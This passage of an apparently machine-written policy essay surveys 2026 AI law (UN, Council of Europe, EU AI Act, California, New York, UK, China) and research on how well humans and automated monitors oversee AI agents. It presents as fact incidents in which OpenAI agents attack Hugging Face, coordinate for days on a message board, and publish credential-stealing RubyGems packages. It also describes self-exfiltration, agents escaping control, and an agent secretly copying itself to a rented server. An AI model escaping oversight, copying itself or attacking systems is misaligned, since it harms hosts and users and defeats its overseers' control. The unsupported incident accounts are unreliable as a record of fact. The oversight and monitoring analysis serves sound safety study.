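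Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) why it would be hard to give every mind an equal share of resources. Digital minds might be cheap to run and quick to copy, and some might get far more well-being than a person does from the same resources. If every mind received an equal share, whoever made the most copies would soon control nearly everything. Sending resources wherever they produced the most well-being might leave people with nothing. They consider a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and people keep 0.01 per cent. If digital minds made the economy enormously rich, that share could still leave people much better off than they are today.

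Few people would accept such a bargain based on a forecast, and human rights law does not require them to. If a state gave each AI system a share of property or a vote before being able to control copying, it would hand power to whoever owned the most servers. The state would therefore need working limits on replication first. It should also avoid creating minds with strong claims on resources until it has decided how to meet those claims.

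## What current law regulates

The main laws on AI mostly regulate what people use AI systems for, or what the largest developers must test, document and report. None caps how capable a model may be or requires a permit before an agent copies itself. These laws address memory, replication and accumulation indirectly, often through a clause written for another purpose.

The instruments also differ in legal force. An EU regulation binds companies directly, while a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and only once it is in force. Resolutions, open letters and parliamentary reports are not binding, although they may restate duties that a state already has under the UN covenants.

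### Resolution 63/15 of the Human Rights Council

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, adopted its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI. Egypt and Bangladesh led the effort, as El Balad reported, and no state called for a vote. Yuval Shany, a law professor who once chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, summarises the text in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*

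In its 23 operative paragraphs, the Council affirms that international law applies to AI from design to use. It asks states to consider human rights when they write rules for AI, and to act against the harm AI systems do. In the preamble, it endorses human rights due diligence, meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies. The preamble also mentions rights such as privacy and expression, and concerns such as the environment and languages with few digital resources.

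The Council also wants developing countries to have access to open models. This is reasonable under the right to science, but it conflicts with any plan to control copying by keeping model weights secret.

Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* describes two firmer demands. States should ban any application that fails to respect human rights, and a person must oversee any decision involving AI. Taken literally, the second demand would cover even routine decisions such as spam filtering, so governments will have to decide which decisions matter enough to need oversight. The UN human rights office is due to report within a year, and the Council will discuss AI again next June.

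Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. A year earlier, in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) had argued for an international bill of human rights for AI. The resolution does much less. It mostly applies existing rights to a new technology, and it sets no capability threshold or rule about copies.

### Türk's open letter

As UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Türk can advise governments but cannot legislate, so his open letter of 14 September 2026 has no legal force either. But it is far more specific than the resolution and deals directly with agents. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* covers the letter in full.

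Türk asks companies to strengthen their controls, including automated monitoring of how models behave, and to share what they learn from safety incidents. He asks the states that host these companies to require four things:

- independent verification of what agents can do, by technically competent people with access to models, documentation and testing environments
- continuing human rights due diligence
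- reports of serious incidents, whether they occur in testing or after release
- immediate investigation of those incidents by an independent body with full access

The last demand would have changed the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI limited what METR's team could examine.

Türk generally prefers rules about conduct, but he makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, which he wants companies to limit immediately, as a precaution, until researchers have finished making it safe. Like the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, this limit restricts an input to capability, but it has no fixed end. Someone would have to decide when the research was finished, and a cautious official could always ask for more research.

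The precautionary argument is also weaker here than it looks, because using a system to design its successor is research, which the UN committee on economic and social rights protects more strongly than the use of science. A state that turned Türk's request into law would therefore need solid evidence of danger, a test for lifting the limit and regular reviews.

Türk welcomed Amodei's proposal to slow down but called industry self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Others have asked for a treaty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Its supporters gave self-replication without human authorisation as one example of what to ban. A year later, The Next Web found that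 governments had agreed on no such limits.

The UN human rights office has described in more detail the duties states already have. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a report from the office asks states to carry out due diligence themselves when they develop, buy, sell or operate AI, especially for high-risk public and military uses. Unlike a duty on developers alone, this would cover a police force that buys an AI agent to search its records.

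### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the closest thing to a world treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drafted it and opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention was not in force as of September 2026.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but this counts only towards the total of five because the EU is not a member state. The convention will take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month delay, which starts with the last necessary ratification. If that ratification arrived on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on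 1 May.

The Council of Europe lists nineteen states that have signed its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. No EU member state has signed separately from the EU, so the three required ratifications will probably have to come from the fourteen other European signatories. States evidently find it easier to sign than to ratify. Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Armenia as signing in January 2026.

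Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, and governments improve their reputations by signing it, but its institutions have not started work. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor how states apply it, but the conference will not be a court and will not be able to impose penalties.

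The convention's reach over private companies is limited. Under article 3, each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare how it intends to do so. Stoyanova connects this scope with the setting in which governments negotiated the convention, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

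Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private activity to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, because a party that did nothing about companies would breach article 3. But parties can choose from a wide range of measures, and private companies develop nearly all frontier models. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* adds that much of the convention's text encourages states to act instead of giving people precise legal rights.

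#### How the impact assessment works

Parties must also assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The Council of Europe has published a method for these assessments, called HUDERIA, but states may use another.

Suppose a city wants an AI system to sort claims for housing benefit. Its officials first examine the context. Claimants are poor and a wrong refusal may lead to eviction, so the officials may decide that the city should not use AI for the job. If they go on, they talk to tenants and caseworkers about what could go wrong.

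The officials then rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood. A wrong refusal is grave for one family, and the same error may affect thousands. The city can pay the money later but can't give back a lost home. Finally, the officials write a plan to reduce the harms, perhaps by having a caseworker check every refusal. They repeat the exercise when the system or its surroundings change.

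The method could partly account for copying. If the city went from five instances to 500, an error would reach many more claimants, so the rating for scope should rise. But because the officials are assessing effects on claimants, they may never ask whether an agent could start instances on its own, or what it would carry over to the new instances.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed binding law on AI. It applies to public authorities and to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, wherever the companies are based. It sorts most systems by use. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, the act bans some uses, puts strict conditions on high-risk ones, requires transparency for others, and sets no rules for the rest.

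The bans cover social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work and in schools, some predictive policing and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A developer may still build a model able to do all of these, so the bans don't limit capability. One ban does limit accumulation, because it forbids building a facial recognition database from images collected indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It applies to the collecting itself, even if nobody has used the database against anyone.

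#### Human oversight and fundamental rights

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets public benefits. Under article 14 of the EU AI Act, their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure. These requirements are written for a single identifiable system and don't deal with an agent that has left a second instance running somewhere else.

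Article 27 requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start. The duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The city with the housing claims would have to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
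- which groups of people the system may affect, and how it may harm them
- who will oversee the system
- what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

After making the assessment, the city would notify the supervisory authority. The assessment resembles HUDERIA but is legally required. The city would not have to record how many instances it runs. A manufacturer that uses an agent only to run its own warehouse would normally not have to make an assessment.

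Two technical duties come closer to regulating memory. Under article 15, the maker of a high-risk system that keeps learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later ones. This is one of the few rules on AI memory that would apply even if the memory held no personal data. Users of high-risk systems must also keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is long enough for many complaints but not for a tenant who discovers what an agent leaked eight months earlier.

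None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The original act's bans have applied since February 2025.

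The delay gives companies time to prepare and standards bodies time to write usable standards. But people who lose a job or a benefit because of a faulty system will not have these protections for another sixteen months. During that time, states still have a duty under the covenants to prevent foreseeable harm.

#### Powerful general-purpose models

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including those the act presumes to carry systemic risk because of how much computation was used to train them. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce those risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce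 them with fines since 2 August 2026.

These rules apply to developers and use capability mainly to decide which of them have duties. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, and an annex lists what it should consider, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can access. Recital 110 of the act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. This is the act's clearest reference to replication, but it forbids nothing because recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create duties themselves.

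A voluntary *code of practice* gives developers a way to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also lists the ability to self-replicate among the capabilities they should take into account. OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused in 2025. A company that refuses must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

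The EU has so far relied heavily on what AI companies tell it. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to evaluate advanced models itself and should have the capacity to do so in 2027.

#### When a model copies itself out

A duty to report incidents is useful when an AI system replicates itself, because an early report may let hosts remove the first few copies. It is unclear whether the reporting duty in the EU AI Act covers replication. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) traces the problem to the act's history. Legislators defined a "serious incident" with systems for particular uses in mind, and did not change the definition when they added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

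An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore probably had nothing to report.

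The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Signatories of the code of practice accept a similar duty and have five days to report such a breach. The guidelines and the code do not bind the courts.

LawAI defends the broader reading by arguing that the duty exists to keep regulators informed and that EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose and context. A company facing a fine could reasonably object, because the proportionality test requires a clear law and the act's definition does not clearly cover a cyberattack that causes no physical damage. The EU should therefore amend the definition rather than rely on a court to interpret it broadly.

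OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, which became famous, to the AI Office, even though the attack took place weeks before the Commission gained its power to impose fines. But it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Such uneven reporting is roughly what one would expect when the duty to report is unclear.

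The act also leaves a gap for models that never leave the laboratory, because it essentially covers models on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that it mainly blames for the Hugging Face attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the agents were already at work. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural basis for the report, which then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report. This gap matters because a laboratory's newest and least tested models are the most likely to do something nobody has seen before.

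LawAI suggests covering internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. It also suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation authorities do for pilots. This would probably lead to more reports, especially of near misses. But the protection should not extend to claims by victims, or a company could avoid paying compensation by filing a report.

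### American states and the White House accord

The United States has no general federal law on advanced AI. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws on frontier AI.

California's SB 53, the first US state law on frontier AI safety, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office and protect employees who raise concerns. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Both laws use their thresholds to determine which developers have duties.

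The law mentions loss of control and the theft of weights, but LawAI points out that a developer has to report either only if somebody dies or is injured. If an agent copied its weights to a foreign server and ran there for a month without anybody being hurt, the developer would have no duty to report it under this heading. The developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge. A fourth category covers catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

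An executive order has directed California's officials to recommend a better definition. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events whether or not they cause harm, including the exfiltration of unreleased weights, a model's escape from its developer's control and any cyberattack by a model acting on its own. This rule would be broader than the present one, and clearer because engineers can observe these events. It would place little burden on anyone's rights, because reporting an event doesn't stop people from using or studying a model. LawAI also proposes letting the state compel testimony and requiring developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years, which would help victims who discover the harm late.

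Like other rules based on compute, the 10²⁶ threshold can be hard to apply. Public data do not show whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack crossed it. LawAI would therefore place the reporting duty on the developer, so that a frontier company had to report incidents with any of its foundation models, regardless of size.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in design. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they establish that one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. If the number of copies doubled every week, as in the earlier example, there would be about a third more copies after three days and more than four times as many after 15.

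The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of these laws. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It regulates how developers govern themselves, but relies only on the companies' promises to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise them. It might still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which could include advertising audits that never took place. But the accord gives no rights to people injured by an AI system.

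### The United Kingdom

The UK has no AI act, and in September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for one. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that many existing laws may apply to AI but together they are "patchy and confused", with several regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

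The committee recommends a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, risk-based rules for other uses, and strong sanctions. Most of these proposals concern how AI is used, but one concerns who is responsible for preventing harm. Large developers can currently pass liability by contract to the businesses that deploy their systems, even when those businesses cannot inspect the model. The committee wants the duty to prevent harm to fall on whoever is best able to prevent it.

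This principle would also be useful for regulating replication and accumulation. A café that rents an ordering agent can't stop the agent from starting copies of itself on the developer's servers, but the developer can. However, the committee can only make recommendations, and a government that puts growth first doesn't have to follow them.

### China, and Risse's comparison

China's binding rules for AI services offered to the public regulate use and content far more than capability. Since 2023, providers of generative AI have had to prevent their systems from producing illegal content, including anything the authorities regard as subversive. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to models that a laboratory develops but does not offer to the public, a gap that also exists in EU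 law.

Chinese law regulates memory about people. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and to delete it once it has served its purpose. In December 2025, regulators published draft rules for AI companions that included an option for users to delete their chat history. Rules on such humanlike services took effect in July 2026.

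How well these protections work depends on who can enforce them, and against whom. Risse notes in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that Chinese data law protects citizens from companies but preserves the state's access to data without meaningful independent oversight. The authorities in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, DNA collection and compulsory software on people's devices to monitor and detain Uyghurs. A rule that made companies delete old records would do little to protect people whose records the state had already copied.

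Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that AI regulation serves human rights only if the regulator has three things at once: *governance reach*, the practical power to make developers obey; *technological power*, which requires the important companies and computers to be within its jurisdiction; and a *rights commitment* that limits both the state and the market. In his view, China lacks the rights commitment, the United States has technological power without governance reach, and the EU has the rights commitment without technological power. He stresses that each has at most two of the three, and he harshly criticizes America's record on rights.

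The comparison explains well why no bloc's law can simply serve as a global model. It also explains the position of a smaller country, which may have to choose between Chinese surveillance technology, lightly regulated American services and European rules for products that Europe does not make.

Risse probably overstates the need for technological power. A city without an AI laboratory can still forbid live facial recognition in its streets, and the ban will protect people as long as the police obey it. Access to a large market also gives a regulator some influence over foreign companies, as OpenAI's report to the AI Office suggests. Risse's argument is stronger for replication. If an agent copies itself from a server in Texas to one in Singapore, a European authority may learn about it but can't switch off either machine.

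### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom it binds or addresses | What it mainly regulates | Memory, replication or accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 63/15 | No | States, and companies indirectly | Use and state policy | None directly |
| Türk's letter | No | States and frontier companies | The developer; also capability, through self-improvement | Opposes legal personality for AI |
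| Framework Convention | Not yet in force | States that ratify | Use, mainly by public authorities | Copies may affect the rating of a harm |
| AI Act, banned practices | Yes | Companies and public bodies | Use | Bans indiscriminate face databases |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 | Makers and users of the systems | Use | Feedback from learning; logs |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes | Developers of the largest models | The developer | Treats self-replication as a possible risk |
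| EU code of practice | Only by signature | Developers that sign | The developer | Reports of self-exfiltration |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developers | The developer | Stolen weights and loss of control, if somebody is hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The developer | No limit on any of them |
| White House accord | No | Six companies | The developer | No limit on any of them |
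| UK committee's report | No | The British government | Use and the developer | No limit on any of them |
| China's AI and data laws | Yes | Mainly companies | Use and content | Deletion of personal data |

### Memory is covered best, replication and accumulation hardly at all

Current law regulates memory most fully, through data protection statutes that predate AI assistants. These statutes cover personal data, but not an aim or plan that one AI instance leaves for the next if it contains no personal data.

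These instruments treat replication mainly as a risk to assess and an event to report, usually in the form of weights leaving a secure location. This misses many cases, including an agent that starts a thousand extra instances through its operator's own account, which moves no weights, and a model whose weights are already public. None of these instruments requires an operator to count its instances or a hosting company to remove unauthorised ones by a deadline.

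AI law barely regulates accumulation by agents. Banking, competition and human rights law restrain it somewhat, but these laws are not specific to AI. None of the instruments caps an agent's balance or requires every wallet to be linked to a named person. The ban on face databases is an exception for one kind of data, and it suggests that legislators can limit accumulation directly when they can describe exactly what they fear.

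Suppose a bookshop in Lyon runs an agent on a model with published weights. The agent rents a server abroad with money from a cryptocurrency wallet, then installs the model and copies its notes there. The bookshop is not a frontier developer, selling books is not a high-risk use, and copying public weights is not exfiltration. If the notes include customers' names and what they read, the bookshop has probably suffered a personal data breach and would have 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the data protection authority. If the notes contain only prices and the aim of undercutting every rival in the city, the bookshop probably has no duty to tell anyone about the copy.

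## How well people supervise AI systems

A law that covered the Lyon bookshop's agent would work only if somebody noticed the second server. Many rules on AI, including article 14 of the EU's AI Act, rely on a person to notice such problems and step in. Researchers have tested how well people do this in tasks ranging from reading court files to supervising coding agents.

### Oversight and control

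Laws tend to use "human oversight" for two different activities, which *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates. *Control* means acting before or during an operation to prevent failures. *Oversight*, in the paper's narrower sense, means setting policy from above or examining what has already happened. A bank exercises control when its software blocks every payment above a set amount. It exercises oversight when an auditor reads last month's payments, finds a fraud and has the rules changed. Oversight prevents the next failure only if it leads to better control, and it can't do that if the auditor can't recognise a fraud.

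Oversight and control sometimes overlap. An inspector who rejects faulty parts at the end of a production line oversees the machines and is also part of the factory's control over what it sells. Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers to write down, for each risk, which method addresses it, what people do and how the method can fail.

People can supervise an agent by approving each action before the agent takes it, which is called control. This can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for a person to decide on every action. People can also review a sample of past actions, which is called oversight. This takes much less labour but suits errors that people can undo, such as a transfer that the bank can reverse.

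People can also control a system by keeping the power to stop it, but this works only if they can notice the danger, decide what to do and shut the system down before the harm is done. If an agent can delete a customer database in five seconds, a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to understand the alarm cannot save it. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face and could have ended the runs, yet the agents used their message board for days.

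### Why human review often fails

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), University of Michigan researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use and shift the blame for errors from the agency to its frontline staff. For example, an official who signs 80 computer-generated refusals a day may be blamed for a mistake that someone else built into the program.

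*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts an older experiment in which Green and a colleague gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in people's decisions, because they anchored on it and so passed on the algorithmic bias they were supposed to correct.

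*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. Five of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to be careful. A benefits officer who knows the rules and cares about the result may therefore do better than the typical participant in these studies.

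People also make the opposite mistake, known as *algorithm aversion*. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. A general instruction to distrust the machine would therefore replace some errors with others. Reviewers need evidence that helps them tell good advice from bad, but this is hard to provide. In two studies of people judging an AI system they knew was usually right, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no simple way to help them.

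### Checking an agent's work

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people with basic or better Python skills to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

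Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on tasks where they failed, but they probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it.

People also seemed more alert just after seeing the agent fail. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This alertness may fade quickly, though the samples are small.

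An agent's actions can be harder to judge than its code, because the reason an action is wrong may lie several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file's name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

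The team asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
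| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence. Assembling it may have helped further, but the estimate is also compatible with no effect. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer and people get used to clicking "approve". Hossain and colleagues also note that in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a design that helped people find errors faster increased their false confidence.

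*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an AI assistant better when they set the rules in advance. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the seven. Those who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action blocked only about 40 per cent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

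Yan assigned participants only partly at random, and some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But about a third of those who had to approve each action also let the assistant read private messages. Participants felt in control under every arrangement, so asking users whether they feel in control cannot show that a company's supervision works.

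Professionals also skip checks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than others, so warnings alone probably won't help much. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported. Only 20 per cent of these developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so the rest would have little to examine after an accident.

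One cause of poor supervision is the number of approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. Software that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking could therefore permanently allow actions that a user approved only because they were tired or rushed.

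### More actions than people can check

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, each agent acts once a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to check an action. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's hacking test ran on a similar scale, and 30 seconds is within the range of median times in the experiment on approvals. The company would need 15,000 reviewers working at any moment (30,000 × 0.5). To cover all 168 hours of the week with reviewers who work 40 hours each, it would have to employ 63,000 of them.

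Checking a random 1 per cent of actions would take only 150 reviewers at a time. If 100 actions were bad and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being checked, the chance of checking at least one would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance of catching at least one would be as high only if reviewers recognised every bad action they checked. If they recognised 39 per cent of the bad actions they checked, the rate at which the programmers fixed hidden defects, it would fall to about 32 per cent.

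The company has to sample from the actions of all its agents. If one agent committed all 100 bad actions and the company reviewed everything done by a random 1 per cent of its agents, it would have a 1 per cent chance of finding any of them. Sampling is useful for detecting repeated bad actions, because finding one can lead the company to stop the agents responsible. It does little to protect people from individual harmful actions, because 99 per cent of actions go unchecked.

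A company can use its reviewers better by choosing which actions they review according to the consequences. If one action in 1,000 moved money, deleted data or started a copy, 15 reviewers on duty could approve all of these in advance, at 30 a minute. But this works only if the actions are sorted reliably. An automatic classifier that Yan tested failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in categories that a user had forbidden, and the invoice file would probably have passed as an ordinary email. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who begin supervising before the agent starts, when they configure it and plan its work. A limit on access set at that stage doesn't require someone to make decisions every minute.

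### What automated monitoring adds

Software can check every action. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file and compares the result with the user's instructions. A check typically took 24 milliseconds, so about 12 small servers could keep up with the 30,000 agents. The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, or 89 per cent. Blocking every action that it flagged or could not classify reduced the number of runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

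The monitor's detection rate for violations spread over several steps fell from 86 per cent to 64 per cent when it had records of only some of the agent's activity, and to 75 per cent when attackers adapted their methods.

If bad actions were rare, most of the monitor's alarms would be false, as with a host's search for rogue accounts. The monitor flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 were bad, the company would have 30 bad actions a minute. The monitor would catch about 27 of them but also flag about 1,250 harmless ones. Checking every alarm would take roughly 640 reviewers working at once. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms are likely to start approving actions without checking them.

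Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision as coverage × detection × remediation, which are the share of actions checked, the share of failures found among them, and the share of those failures that someone corrects. In one of Yan's conditions, a model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, and people approved 46 per cent of them. If reviewers approved the same share of the bad actions that the monitor caught, the result would be 1 × 0.89 × 0.54 = 0.48, so about half of all bad actions would still go ahead. The figures come from unrelated experiments, but they show how weak human review can undo much of the benefit of a good detector. Blocking flagged actions automatically would avoid this, but at these rates it would also stop 1,250 harmless actions a minute.

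Monitoring also doesn't settle who is responsible for a missed error. Suppose the monitor fails to flag the invoice file, a reviewer who saw no warning approves the request, and the auditor receives confidential prices. The monitor's developer may blame the company for keeping poor records, while the company may say that it relied on the developer's test results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a *tracing* condition, under which people can assign responsibility for a system's behaviour if they can trace it to someone who understood the system and could influence it.

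The reviewer does not meet that condition, but a manager does if she chose the monitor, knew that it missed 11 per cent of violations in tests and decided which alarms would block an action. The company should name that manager before the agents start work and give her the test results. This would fit the UK committee's view that the duty to prevent harm belongs to whoever can best prevent it. It would also give the injured customer someone to hold to account besides the reviewer who clicked "approve".

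### What makes supervision meaningful to the person affected

Suppose a city uses an AI system to sort housing benefit claims. The city refuses Daniel's claim, and a caseworker checks the refusal. Her check is valuable to him only if it could have changed the result.

A supervisor needs to be able to judge a claim without the system's help and to know what kinds of mistakes the system makes. Practice in using AI tools does not seem to be a substitute, since programmers' experience with agents did not help them find defects.

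She also needs enough time. If she has to check 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each, which is too little to read Daniel's tenancy agreement and payslips. Green observed that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Hindi reported in *Green* (2025). The city should set the caseload by how long a careful decision takes.

The person supervising the system needs real authority to overrule it. If she can agree with one click but must write a page to disagree, she will probably agree too often, just as people in the labelling experiment corrected fewer errors when corrections took more effort. Her manager should not count disagreements against her, and she should be able to have the system suspended if she keeps seeing the same error.

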